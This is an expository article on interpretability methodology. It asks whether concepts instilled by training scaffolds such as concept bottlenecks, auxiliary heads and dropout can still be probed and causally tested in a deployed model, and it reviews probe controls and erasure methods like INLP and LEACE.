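# Does interpretable structure survive when the training scaffold is removed?

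## Training scaffolds and what can remain after them

A training scaffold is a component, loss or restriction that developers apply to a neural network during training to shape its internal representations, and remove before deployment. Some scaffolds are meant to make a network readable by tying parts of its internal state to properties that people have names for. The deployed model no longer displays those properties. It may still represent them, and it may still rely on them, but each claim has to be tested.

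A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a knee x-ray, into an output, such as an arthritis grade, through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers computed between input and output are called hidden activations, and the full list at one layer is that layer's hidden state. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which ordinarily measures only how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. Many different arrangements of hidden activations give equally good outputs, so ordinary training does not require any single activation to represent something a person would recognise.

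A concept is a human-named property of the input, such as "wing colour" or "bone spur present", and a concept label is its recorded value for one example. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses two datasets with such labels. One has 36,369 data points from knee x-rays, for which radiologists recorded ten clinical variables, such as joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification, as well as the overall grade. The other has 11,788 bird photographs, each labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes and the species.

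### The three main scaffolds

A concept bottleneck is a layer of predicted concepts through which all information is meant to pass on its way to the output. Koh and colleagues build one by resizing a network's layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. The first part of the network, g, maps the input x to the concepts, and the second part, f, maps the concepts to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Joint training minimises the task loss on f(g(x)) plus λ times the concept loss on g(x), where λ sets the weight of the concept loss. Because f receives only the predicted concepts, a radiologist can change "bone spur" to "no bone spur" and see how the predicted grade changes. However, a predicted concept score can carry information beyond the concept's value, a problem known as concept leakage.

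An auxiliary head is a small extra output layer that predicts concepts from a hidden layer during training. Unlike a bottleneck, it sits beside the main path, so the main prediction doesn't pass through it. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, attached such a head to a network that judges whether a tower of blocks will fall, and had it predict where in the tower the instability begins. They trained the network on the combined loss L_y + λ·L_s, where L_y is the loss for the main task and L_s is the loss for the head. When λ is above zero, the head's errors also adjust the layers beneath it, and those layers come to hold the information the head needs. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, attached linear heads to a small language model, Pythia-160M, and had them predict which of a chosen set of words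 occur in the text. Dingeto calls a concept "designated" if a head was trained to predict it, which separates it from concepts the scaffold never covered.

Dropout needs no concept labels. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) randomly switch off units each time the network processes a training example, keeping each unit with probability p, often 0.5 for hidden units. Their aim was to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training examples. Because any of a unit's partners may be absent, the unit has to do something useful by itself or with a few others, and Srivastava and colleagues expect this to break up complicated joint codes spread over many units. That gives some hope of finding separate, meaningful parts after training, but nothing in dropout makes a unit correspond to a human category.

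### Why developers remove them

The most obvious reason to remove a training scaffold is to save computation when the model is used. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025) describes a network for microscope images with three auxiliary heads that are used only in training, and justifies removing them on the grounds that they then add no computation at deployment. *LoopTrack* (2026), a system for following an object through video, also drops its auxiliary branches at inference. The heads in both systems predict the task's own targets rather than concepts, but removing concept heads would work the same way. With dropout the saving is far larger, because a network of n units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks and averaging all their outputs is infeasible.

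Loss of accuracy is a concern mainly for bottlenecks. People may choose a list of concepts that omits information the task needs, and the narrow layer then blocks that information. In Koh and colleagues' bird task, the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck performed no worse than the standard network.

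The third reason, missing concept labels, is weaker than it looks, because a bottleneck predicts its concepts from the input and so runs without labels. Labels are needed to train it, to check its concept predictions on new data and to correct those predictions by hand. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that concept labels do not exist for some tasks. A developer who wants to keep training a model on new, unlabelled examples cannot compute the concept loss on them, and may drop the scaffold for that reason.

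### What removal does to the network

Removing an auxiliary head does not change the model's main output, because the head takes input from a hidden layer and feeds nothing back. Koh and colleagues note that, conversely, when concepts appear only in an auxiliary loss, editing the predicted concept has no effect on the answer. The head affects the deployed model only through the weights that its loss helped to set. Removing it therefore cannot destroy anything in the hidden layer. This leaves open whether the output ever depended on the concepts, and whether they last if training continues without the head.

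Taking out a bottleneck changes the function. In the bird model, f expects 112 concept scores and returns a score for each of 200 species. Without the concept layer it has no input of the right shape, and somebody must fit a new output layer to the wider layer underneath. The new layer can give weight to anything it finds there, including information that the bottleneck used to block. (There is one harmless case. If the concept layer and f are both purely linear, a developer can multiply their weight matrices into one and the function stays the same. But the merged matrix passes on no more than the 112 scores did, so this gains no accuracy.)

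Removing a working part harms a network less if the rest has had time to adjust. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) gives a clear example, although its scaffold was meant to make learning easier and had nothing to do with readability. The network stores pairs of items in a memory matrix and must later recall them. During training, an extra numerical step reconditions the matrix whenever the network reads from it. When Aquino-Michaels removed this step abruptly from nine successful models, seven still solved the task, with accuracy five to nine points lower. When the step was faded out during training, starting after each run had learned to recall, 13 of 16 runs succeeded, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. The same number succeeded with the step left in place. However, recall accuracy measures only behaviour. A network can recover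 its accuracy after such a change by reorganising itself, which could also rearrange its concepts.

Switching off dropout changes only how activations are combined. Every unit is now present, so Srivastava and colleagues multiply each unit's outgoing weights by p, the probability that it was kept during training, without refitting them. Suppose a unit has activation 4, an outgoing weight of 0.5 and p = 0.5. In training it contributes 2 to the next layer half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. In use the weight becomes 0.25 and the contribution is always 1. The match is exact for the sum that enters the next unit but approximate for the whole network, because applying a nonlinear function to an average generally gives a different result from averaging its outputs. The units also now all run together, which never happened in training because dropout kept only a random subset each time.

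### What "the structure survives" can mean

Three different claims go under this phrase, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a fresh probe can read it from the activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher fits to the activations of an already trained network while leaving the network's weights unchanged. In Fuchs and colleagues' formula, a probe is the head with λ set to zero. A fresh probe is one fitted after training, on the deployed model's activations. Reusing the old auxiliary head would be a poorer test, because the head and network trained together and may have adapted to each other. For this reason, Dingeto measures decodability only with independently fitted probes.

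A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept, so that changing the concept's representation changes the output in the expected way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's philosophical version of this claim, which requires the system to use the information its activations carry about a property to perform a given task. Use is therefore relative to the task. For example, a network might use bone spurs to grade arthritis but ignore them when estimating the patient's age.

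The usual tool is ablation, which removes a part or direction of the representation and measures how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use a simple version in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They break a hidden state h into component directions, subtract the contribution of a chosen few, and run the rest of the network on what is left. A probe cannot replace ablation. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers fit the probe separately from the original model, so its accuracy shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. Probes also extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. In the language model that Tiwari and colleagues examined, removing directions that mattered to a probe for truth but little to the model's own answer flipped only 6% of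 answers.

The strongest claim is that the concepts are sufficient, meaning that they account for the prediction without other information. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) argues that if the concept scores do not determine the model's output, the model is probably relying on something the concepts leave out. A model can easily use a concept and still fail this requirement. Koh and colleagues describe a bottleneck with a side channel, which carries information from the input to the output without passing through the concept layer. Editing the concept "bone spur" in such a model would still change the grade, but an unknown share of the grade would come from the side channel.

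*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures sufficiency with a completeness score, found by training a small network to recover the model's prediction from the concept scores alone. A high score shows that the concepts are enough to reproduce the answer, but only an intervention can show that the network uses them to compute it. In the bird data, for example, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of one species the same attributes, so an attribute list identifies the species unless two species share that list. Accurate attribute scores would then recover the answers of any accurate classifier, including one that relied on an entirely different feature.

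### A hidden state of two numbers

A very small network can show how the claims differ. Suppose its hidden state for each knee x-ray consists of two numbers. The first, h₁, measures how narrow the joint space is, from 0 to 1. The second, h₂, is +1 if there is a bone spur and −1 if there is none. The output layer computes the grade as 3·h₁, and the concept head predicts a spur whenever h₂ is above zero. If the correct grades in this example depend on narrowing alone, the task loss and the concept loss are both at their minimum, so more training would not change the network.

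| X-ray | Bone spur | h₁ | h₂ | Grade (3·h₁) | Grade after setting h₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.2 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | no | 0.2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | yes | 0.8 | +1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| D | no | 0.8 | −1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Removing the head leaves every grade unchanged, because 3·h₁ contains no term from it. A new probe fitted to the pairs can classify all four x-rays correctly with a weight of 0 on h₁ and 1 on h₂. Ablating the concept by setting h₂ to 0 everywhere makes A identical to B and C identical to D, so no probe can find the spur better than chance. The grades still don't change, which shows that the model never used the concept even though it was perfectly decodable. Dingeto reports a similar result in a trained model, where a probe could check that designated content was present, but replacing the activations that held it barely changed the model's behaviour.

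Now suppose the output layer computes 3·h₁ + 0.5·h₂, with the same hidden state and probe. X-ray A now gets 1.1, and the ablation lowers this to 0.6, so the model uses the spur. But A and C both show a spur and receive 1.1 and 2.9, so the spur alone does not determine the grade. If the output is 1.5 + h₂ instead, every x-ray with a spur gets 2.5 and every other one gets 0.5, so this one concept is enough to determine the grade. The probe scores 100% in all three networks because it uses only the hidden state, and the networks differ only in the weights after it.

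Ablation can also mislead. If the network had a third number, h₃, that always equaled h₂, and the grade were 3·h₁ + 0.5·h₃, erasing h₂ would not change any grade. Someone could wrongly conclude that the model ignores bone spurs, when it reads them from h₃. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Here, a probe refitted after the erasure would still find the spur in h₃, showing that the ablation had not removed all the information about it.

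## Probing the deployed model for the concepts

Probing is usually the first test of a deployed model because it needs only labelled examples and one pass of each through the network. However, the score is hard to interpret by itself. If a fresh probe classifies 90% of x-rays correctly for "bone spur", that accuracy may come from the scaffold, ordinary training, something already plain in the image, or the probe itself. Most of the work goes into separating these explanations.

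### The procedure

The researcher must first choose where to probe. The obvious place is the hidden layer that fed the auxiliary head or, if the scaffold was a bottleneck, the layer just underneath it. A language model also has a separate hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the choice of token can matter greatly. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of auxiliary losses in models that process images and text, fitted probes for the correct answer letter at two positions in five model variants. The probes beat a random-label control by more than 25 percentage points at the position where the model produces its answer, but by less than 10 at the position that holds its latent feedback. Someone who probed only the second position would have thought the answer nearly absent. Trying every layer and reporting only the best one overstates the result, since some layer will do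 well by luck. The researcher should choose the layer using separate data or report results for all of them.

Next, the researcher runs the labelled examples through the frozen model, saves each hidden state with its label, and splits the pairs. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course text on interpretability, suggests using 80% to fit the probe, 10% to tune it and 10% for the final test. Related examples have to stay on the same side of the split. If two x-rays of one knee are on opposite sides, the probe can score well by recognising the knee. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and avoids this problem by keeping all trials from one text passage in the same fold. Dingeto splits the held-out text into two contiguous blocks, the first 80% for fitting and the last 20% for testing, though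 a long document can still fall on both sides.

The probe is ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the hidden state and fitting adjusts only W and b. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, and they should not choose its strength using test scores. An early version of Dingeto's analysis used test scores this way, but a rerun with one fixed penalty gave the same results to three decimal places.

Finally, the researcher scores the probe on the test set. Accuracy is the simplest measure, but AUC is more useful for rare concepts. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

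### Why the old head cannot be the judge

Reattaching the old auxiliary head would be a poor test, since it may have adapted to the network during training. If the network has trained further since the head was removed, the head may also fail on information that a new probe could still read. The head's training record is no better evidence. When Dingeto trained a head to predict 512 mostly rare words, it lowered its loss by always predicting "absent", and fresh probes found that it had made nothing decodable.

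*Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) trained a probe alongside an image network, then froze the network and fitted a new probe from random starting weights. The old and new probes scored 80.1% and 79.8% on a ten-class image task, and 47.6% and 47.3% on a hundred-class one. The experiment blocked label information from reaching the network, so the network could not adapt to its probe. An auxiliary head is meant to send its errors into the network, so these small gaps are weak evidence about scaffolds.

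### Twin models and uncovered concepts

The most useful comparison for judging a scaffold is a twin model trained the same way without it. Applying the same probe procedure to the twin, on the same examples, shows how much of the concept is readable after ordinary training alone. In Dingeto's experiment, the twin received the same text in the same order, and probes on it reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.80 for the designated words. A score of 0.80 from the scaffolded model would therefore have been no evidence that the scaffold worked.

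Dingeto's never-designated words, which the scaffold did not cover, stayed at the twin's level in all eight scaffolded runs. This rules out the explanation that the scaffolded model simply has tidier activations that make every concept easier to probe, because these words would then have improved over the twin too. Some concepts are harder to read than others, so raw scores for covered and uncovered concepts are not directly comparable. It is safer to compare how far each concept rises above its own score in the twin.

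Suppose a hospital has a model for grading knee x-rays. The developer trained it with a head for predicting bone spurs and later removed that head. Of 1,000 test x-rays, 300 show a spur.

| What gives the answer (invented figures) | Accuracy | Spurs found, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no spur" | 70% | 0 |
| Fresh probe on an untrained network | 74% | 60 |
| Fresh probe on the twin model | 82% | 160 |
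| Fresh probe on the deployed model | 94% | 255 |

The deployed model's 94% is 24 points above the base rate, but only 12 of those points, its lead over the twin, can be credited to the scaffold. Ordinary training accounts for another 8, and passing the image through a network of that shape accounts for the remaining 4. Suppose also that probe accuracy for calcification, which the head never covered, rises from 85% in the twin to 86% in the deployed model. Then a general gain in readability explains perhaps one of the 12 points.

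With 1,000 x-rays, the random choice of test images could move the difference by about 3 points either way. Random variation between training runs may matter more. If three twins with different random starting weights scored 79%, 82% and 86%, the difference would range from 8 to 15 points depending on the twin, and testing only one would not reveal that range.

A twin can also score so high that the deployed model can't do much better. If the twin reached 93%, we could attribute almost none of the decodability of spurs to the scaffold, however well the deployed model scored.

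### Random labels

A probe is itself a trained model, and with enough capacity it can learn a task that the network never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Each distinct word in a corpus is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps that tag wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

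They tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, and the difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5, because it could memorise most of the random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

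*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on random tags cannot be attributed to the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the representation lets it tell the words apart.

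The control labels also have to repeat as the real labels do. If every x-ray gets its own random label, nothing learned from one applies to another, and any probe will score at chance on new x-rays. This can expose a faulty split but is little help in detecting memorisation. Koh and colleagues' bird data need a stricter control, because all birds of one species have the same recorded attributes. A researcher could invent an attribute and assign it to species at random. If a probe predicts the invented attribute as well as "wing colour", it may only be recognising species. Fitting the probe on some species and testing it on others would help to show whether it is, since only a real attribute should carry over to new species.

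Current work uses similar designs. *Refit the Probe* trains a control probe on labels that have been moved, as whole sequences, from one input to another. The control has the same capacity as the real probe and is trained the same way, and the procedure is repeated ten times for each of three trained models. In the simplest task, the control stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

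### A control that was too similar

Controls can fail too. While auditing a different, larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto fitted probes for specific facts in a text and, as a control, scored them on activations from the wrong document. Dingeto first mismatched the pairs by shifting the data by one row. The control should have scored at chance but reached 0.163. Neighbouring rows were often two positions in the same document, so many of the "wrong" activations held the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score to exactly chance.

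An inflated control score narrows the gap to the real score, which makes content look less decodable than it is. That error would have favored Dingeto's argument, in an audit of this model, that its activations held few specific facts. Near-duplicates on both sides of a train/test split raise the probe's score and make content look more decodable than it is. To avoid both errors, the researcher has to know which rows share a source before shuffling anything.

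### Untrained networks

Information can pass through a network that has learned nothing. Random layers scramble their input, but they need not destroy it, and a probe may be able to unscramble it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. It recommends running the same probe on many copies of the network with random weights. With B copies, the p-value is

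p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model, with 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by wide margins at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed only in the middle layers. The other layers can fail the test and still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

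A researcher can also randomise only part of the network. In Pythia-160M, the model that Dingeto later used, the paper probed for the latitude and longitude of named places. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So training helped, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. For a scaffold, beating an untrained network is a weaker test than beating the twin, because it shows only that training of some kind made the concept more readable. A comparison with the twin is needed to isolate the scaffold's contribution.

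### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is for a probe to predict labels from activations, which accuracy does not show. It treats the probe as a way to send labels. Alice has the activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every label.

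In their "online" version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both then fit the same probe to what Bob has received. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, they refit on everything sent so far, and so on, with blocks that roughly double until the data run out. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, that label costs −log₂p bits. For a yes-or-no concept, a probe that is 90% confident in the right answer needs 0.15 bits, while a probe that is guessing needs a full bit. The total is

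L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂p(correct label),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later labels, each predicted by the latest probe. A concept that the probe picks up from a few examples has a short code. One that it must memorise item by item has a long code, even if accuracy is excellent in the end.

On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%. The real tags needed shorter codes, as they should, at 173,000 bits against 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, and code length in none. Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly. For parts of speech at the next layer, accuracy was 97.8% in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one, while the codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits. Code length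 is therefore attractive when a twin's accuracy is almost as high as the deployed model's, because the scaffold may still have made the concept easier for a probe to learn.

### Current recommendations

Researchers were using untrained networks as a baseline by 2018. Control tasks followed in 2019 and description-length probing in 2020, and recent guidance builds on this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which alternatives they tested against, how uncertain the result is, and whether they claim that information is present or that it has an effect. The alternatives it suggests include partly trained checkpoints and networks with only some layers randomised.

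Other recent papers call for baselines that don't use the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two groups of examples, as well as a random-label control. *Before the Choice* (2026) asks for baselines that reconstruct the property from the input. A hidden state can't contain information about the input that wasn't already in the input, so the interesting question is whether the network has made that information easier to use.

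### Linear or nonlinear

A linear probe can miss a concept that is present in the activations. Suppose two activations have the same sign when an X-ray shows a bone spur and opposite signs when it doesn't. No weighted sum of the two will separate the cases, but a probe with a hidden layer can. However, a flexible probe may compute the concept for itself. *Excess Separability* notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input, so it could find bone spurs in the raw pixels.

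Bau Lab recommends starting with a linear probe and comparing it with a nonlinear one if the linear probe fails. In *Refit the Probe*, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the nonlinear one 0.969. In models with a different kind of supervision, the linear probe scored only 0.560 and the nonlinear one 0.525, so the low score was not due to using a linear probe. Most auxiliary heads in this literature are linear, so a linear probe is also the fairest test of what they were supposed to achieve.

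Some researchers skip fitting and use the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of examples as the concept's direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that random-label controls do not transfer unchanged to such probes, because these probes are not fitted to the data they score.

The model may still represent the concept even if every suitable probe fails. A failed linear probe shows only that the concept is not linearly decodable at that layer and position.

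### Rare and correlated concepts

If a concept occurs in 2% of examples, a probe that always predicts "absent" is 98% accurate. Dingeto's 512-word head benefited from the same imbalance. Balancing the test set, reporting AUC, or counting the positives found avoids this misleading result. In the invented x-ray example, accuracy was 12 points higher for the deployed model than for the twin, but the share of spurs found was 32 points higher, rising from 53% to 85%.

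Correlated concepts are harder to deal with. Bau Lab gives the example of a probe for sentences that mention France. If most of those sentences also mention Paris, the probe may detect Paris instead, and it will score just as well on test sentences where the two occur together as often. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that people who choose a target concept in advance are prone to confirmation bias and may assume too readily that the probe has captured it. A scaffold can have this problem before anyone fits a probe. If spurs and joint narrowing nearly always occur together in the training x-rays, the head could have reached a low loss by detecting narrowing alone.

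Researchers can distinguish a concept from its suspected proxy by testing the probe on examples where only one is present, such as sentences with France but not Paris, or knees with spurs but normal joint space. Where such examples are scarce, they can hold the proxy fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, a gap that position cannot explain.

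### Properties that the task does not need

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless during training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it answer. Another trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes then identified tense in new sentences with 82.79% accuracy for the past-tense network and 82.93% for the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing.

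Much of this came from the input word vectors, which already contained information about words from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a similar network from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. But it stayed above chance and was still about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task.

The researchers then used an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. Probes could still detect c well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less, while their accuracy on the main task held steady, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network encode information it doesn't need.

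Both findings apply to scaffolds. Large deployed models have plenty of spare capacity, so twins may often score well on concepts that nobody designated, and this alone may make the surplus small. And since a network can encode a useless property even when training doesn't reward it, it can surely encode one that a scaffold did reward.

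## Testing whether the model uses the concepts

To test whether a deployed model uses a concept, a researcher changes the concept's representation, runs the remaining layers on the changed state and compares the outputs. The hard part is changing only the concept. The result is misleading if the edit also damages other information, which makes an unused concept look important, or if it misses a second copy of the concept, which makes a used concept look unused.

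### Erasing one direction

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept scores each hidden state by how far it extends along one direction, the probe's weight vector. Let v be that vector, rescaled to length 1. Erasing it from a hidden state h gives

h' = h − (h·v)v,

where h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h·v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). This state has no extent along v. The same holds for every other input after the erasure, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart.

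Whether the output changes depends on the weights applied to the state. An output layer with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives 1.0 both before and after the erasure, while one with weights (1, 0) gives 2 before and 0.8 after. In general, an output w·h falls by (h·v)(w·v). The probe measures only the first factor, and the second depends on later layers. In a deep network those layers are nonlinear, so there is no single w and the researcher has to run them.

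Even a clear drop may not mean that the model uses the erased concept. The weights (1, 0) use only the first number, but erasing v still changes the output because v partly points in the same direction as the weights. If the first number measured joint narrowing, erasing a "bone spur" direction of (0.6, 0.8) would lower the grade even though the model uses only narrowing.

### Erasing every linear trace

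One erasure seldom removes a property completely. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that several directions can each carry part of the property, so a classifier fitted to the erased states often still beats chance. The paper proposes iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in which the researcher fits a linear classifier, erases every direction it uses, fits a new classifier to what remains, and repeats until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

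INLP can remove much of a hidden state. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied it to BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. Erasing each word's grammatical relation, a property with 41 classes, took 738 directions.

*LEACE* (2023) offers a much smaller edit. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at that class's average state. With a convex loss, such as the usual ones, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. If all classes have the same average state, they also have the same average score, so always guessing that score does at least as well as the classifier.

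The method therefore only has to make the averages equal, and it does so with the smallest possible change in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average state over all inputs. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Erasing a yes-or-no concept removes at most one direction. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions. 20 rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech slightly better than by always guessing the most common one.

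The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one activation is +2 or −2, equally often, when an x-ray shows a bone spur, and 0 when it doesn't. The activation's average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE doesn't change it, but a later layer that computes its absolute value can still detect the spur. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

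An AUC away from 0.5 after LEACE does not prove that the erasure failed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in two groups and still rank examples better or worse than chance. For example, if three x-rays with spurs score 0, 0 and 3, and three without spurs each score 1, both groups average 1. Yet the x-ray without a spur scores higher in two thirds of the pairs that compare one from each group.

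### Random directions as a control

Removing 738 of 768 directions would harm performance on almost any task, whatever those directions encoded. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. They measured how often BERT predicted the right word when that word was visible in the input. The intact model did so 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
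|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. Across the six properties tested, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure,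 though six data points are too few to detect one reliably.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the erasure removed only the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the final layer. For coarse parts of speech, this raised accuracy after erasure from 61.9% to 97.3%. The same labels and extra training also improved the intact model by three to four points, so the recovery is weaker evidence of selective erasure than it looks.

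Whether a concept passes the test can depend on the method used to erase it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the first three tests. For fine-grained parts of speech, removing 765 directions with INLP left 14.6% word accuracy, but removing 765 random directions left only 4.9%. Because the random control did more damage, the INLP result is no evidence that the model uses the property. LEACE removed 45 directions and left 71.0%, against 94.0% for 45 random ones, so the same property passed easily. For coarse parts of speech, both methods did more damage than their controls, but accuracy fell by 21 points with INLP and 4 with LEACE, so the claim that a model uses a concept is more reliable than any figure for how much it does.

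A single set of random directions is not enough of a control either. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that a model restricted to as few as three random directions could match its original accuracy or fall far below it, depending on the draw. An unlucky draw could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a concept is irrelevant when the model does use it. It is safer to draw many random sets and check whether the concept's effect falls outside the range of theirs.

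Erasing a concept at a single layer may also miss information that reaches later layers from other positions in the text. *LEACE* therefore erases the concept at every layer, working from first to last because each erasure changes the states that follow. In the language model LLaMA-7B, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia-160M, the loss rose from 0.90 to 2.79, compared with 0.99 after random erasure. A loss of 2.79 is worse than the 2.66 bits per byte from predicting each token by its overall frequency, which ignores context. Losing parts of speech can hardly explain the whole increase, and some of it probably comes from other damage to the model that the random control did not reveal.

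### What to put in the concept's place

Erasing v sets the concept's component to zero, a value that may never have occurred in training. Mean ablation sets the component to its average over a dataset, which removes the differences between inputs but keeps the component at its usual level. Activation patching copies the component from another input. If h·v averages 1.5 over the dataset and equals 1.0 for the other input, erasure sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to 1.5, and activation patching sets it to 1.0.

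| Intervention on h = (2, 1) | New h·v | New state | Output with weights (0.8, −0.6) | Output with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Patching | 1.0 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With weights (1, 0), zero ablation lowers the output by 1.2 and mean ablation by 0.3. The 0.9 difference is an average input's contribution through v, which is the same for every input and so can't show whether the output varies with the concept. Zero ablation can therefore make a component look important merely because later layers depend on a constant value there.

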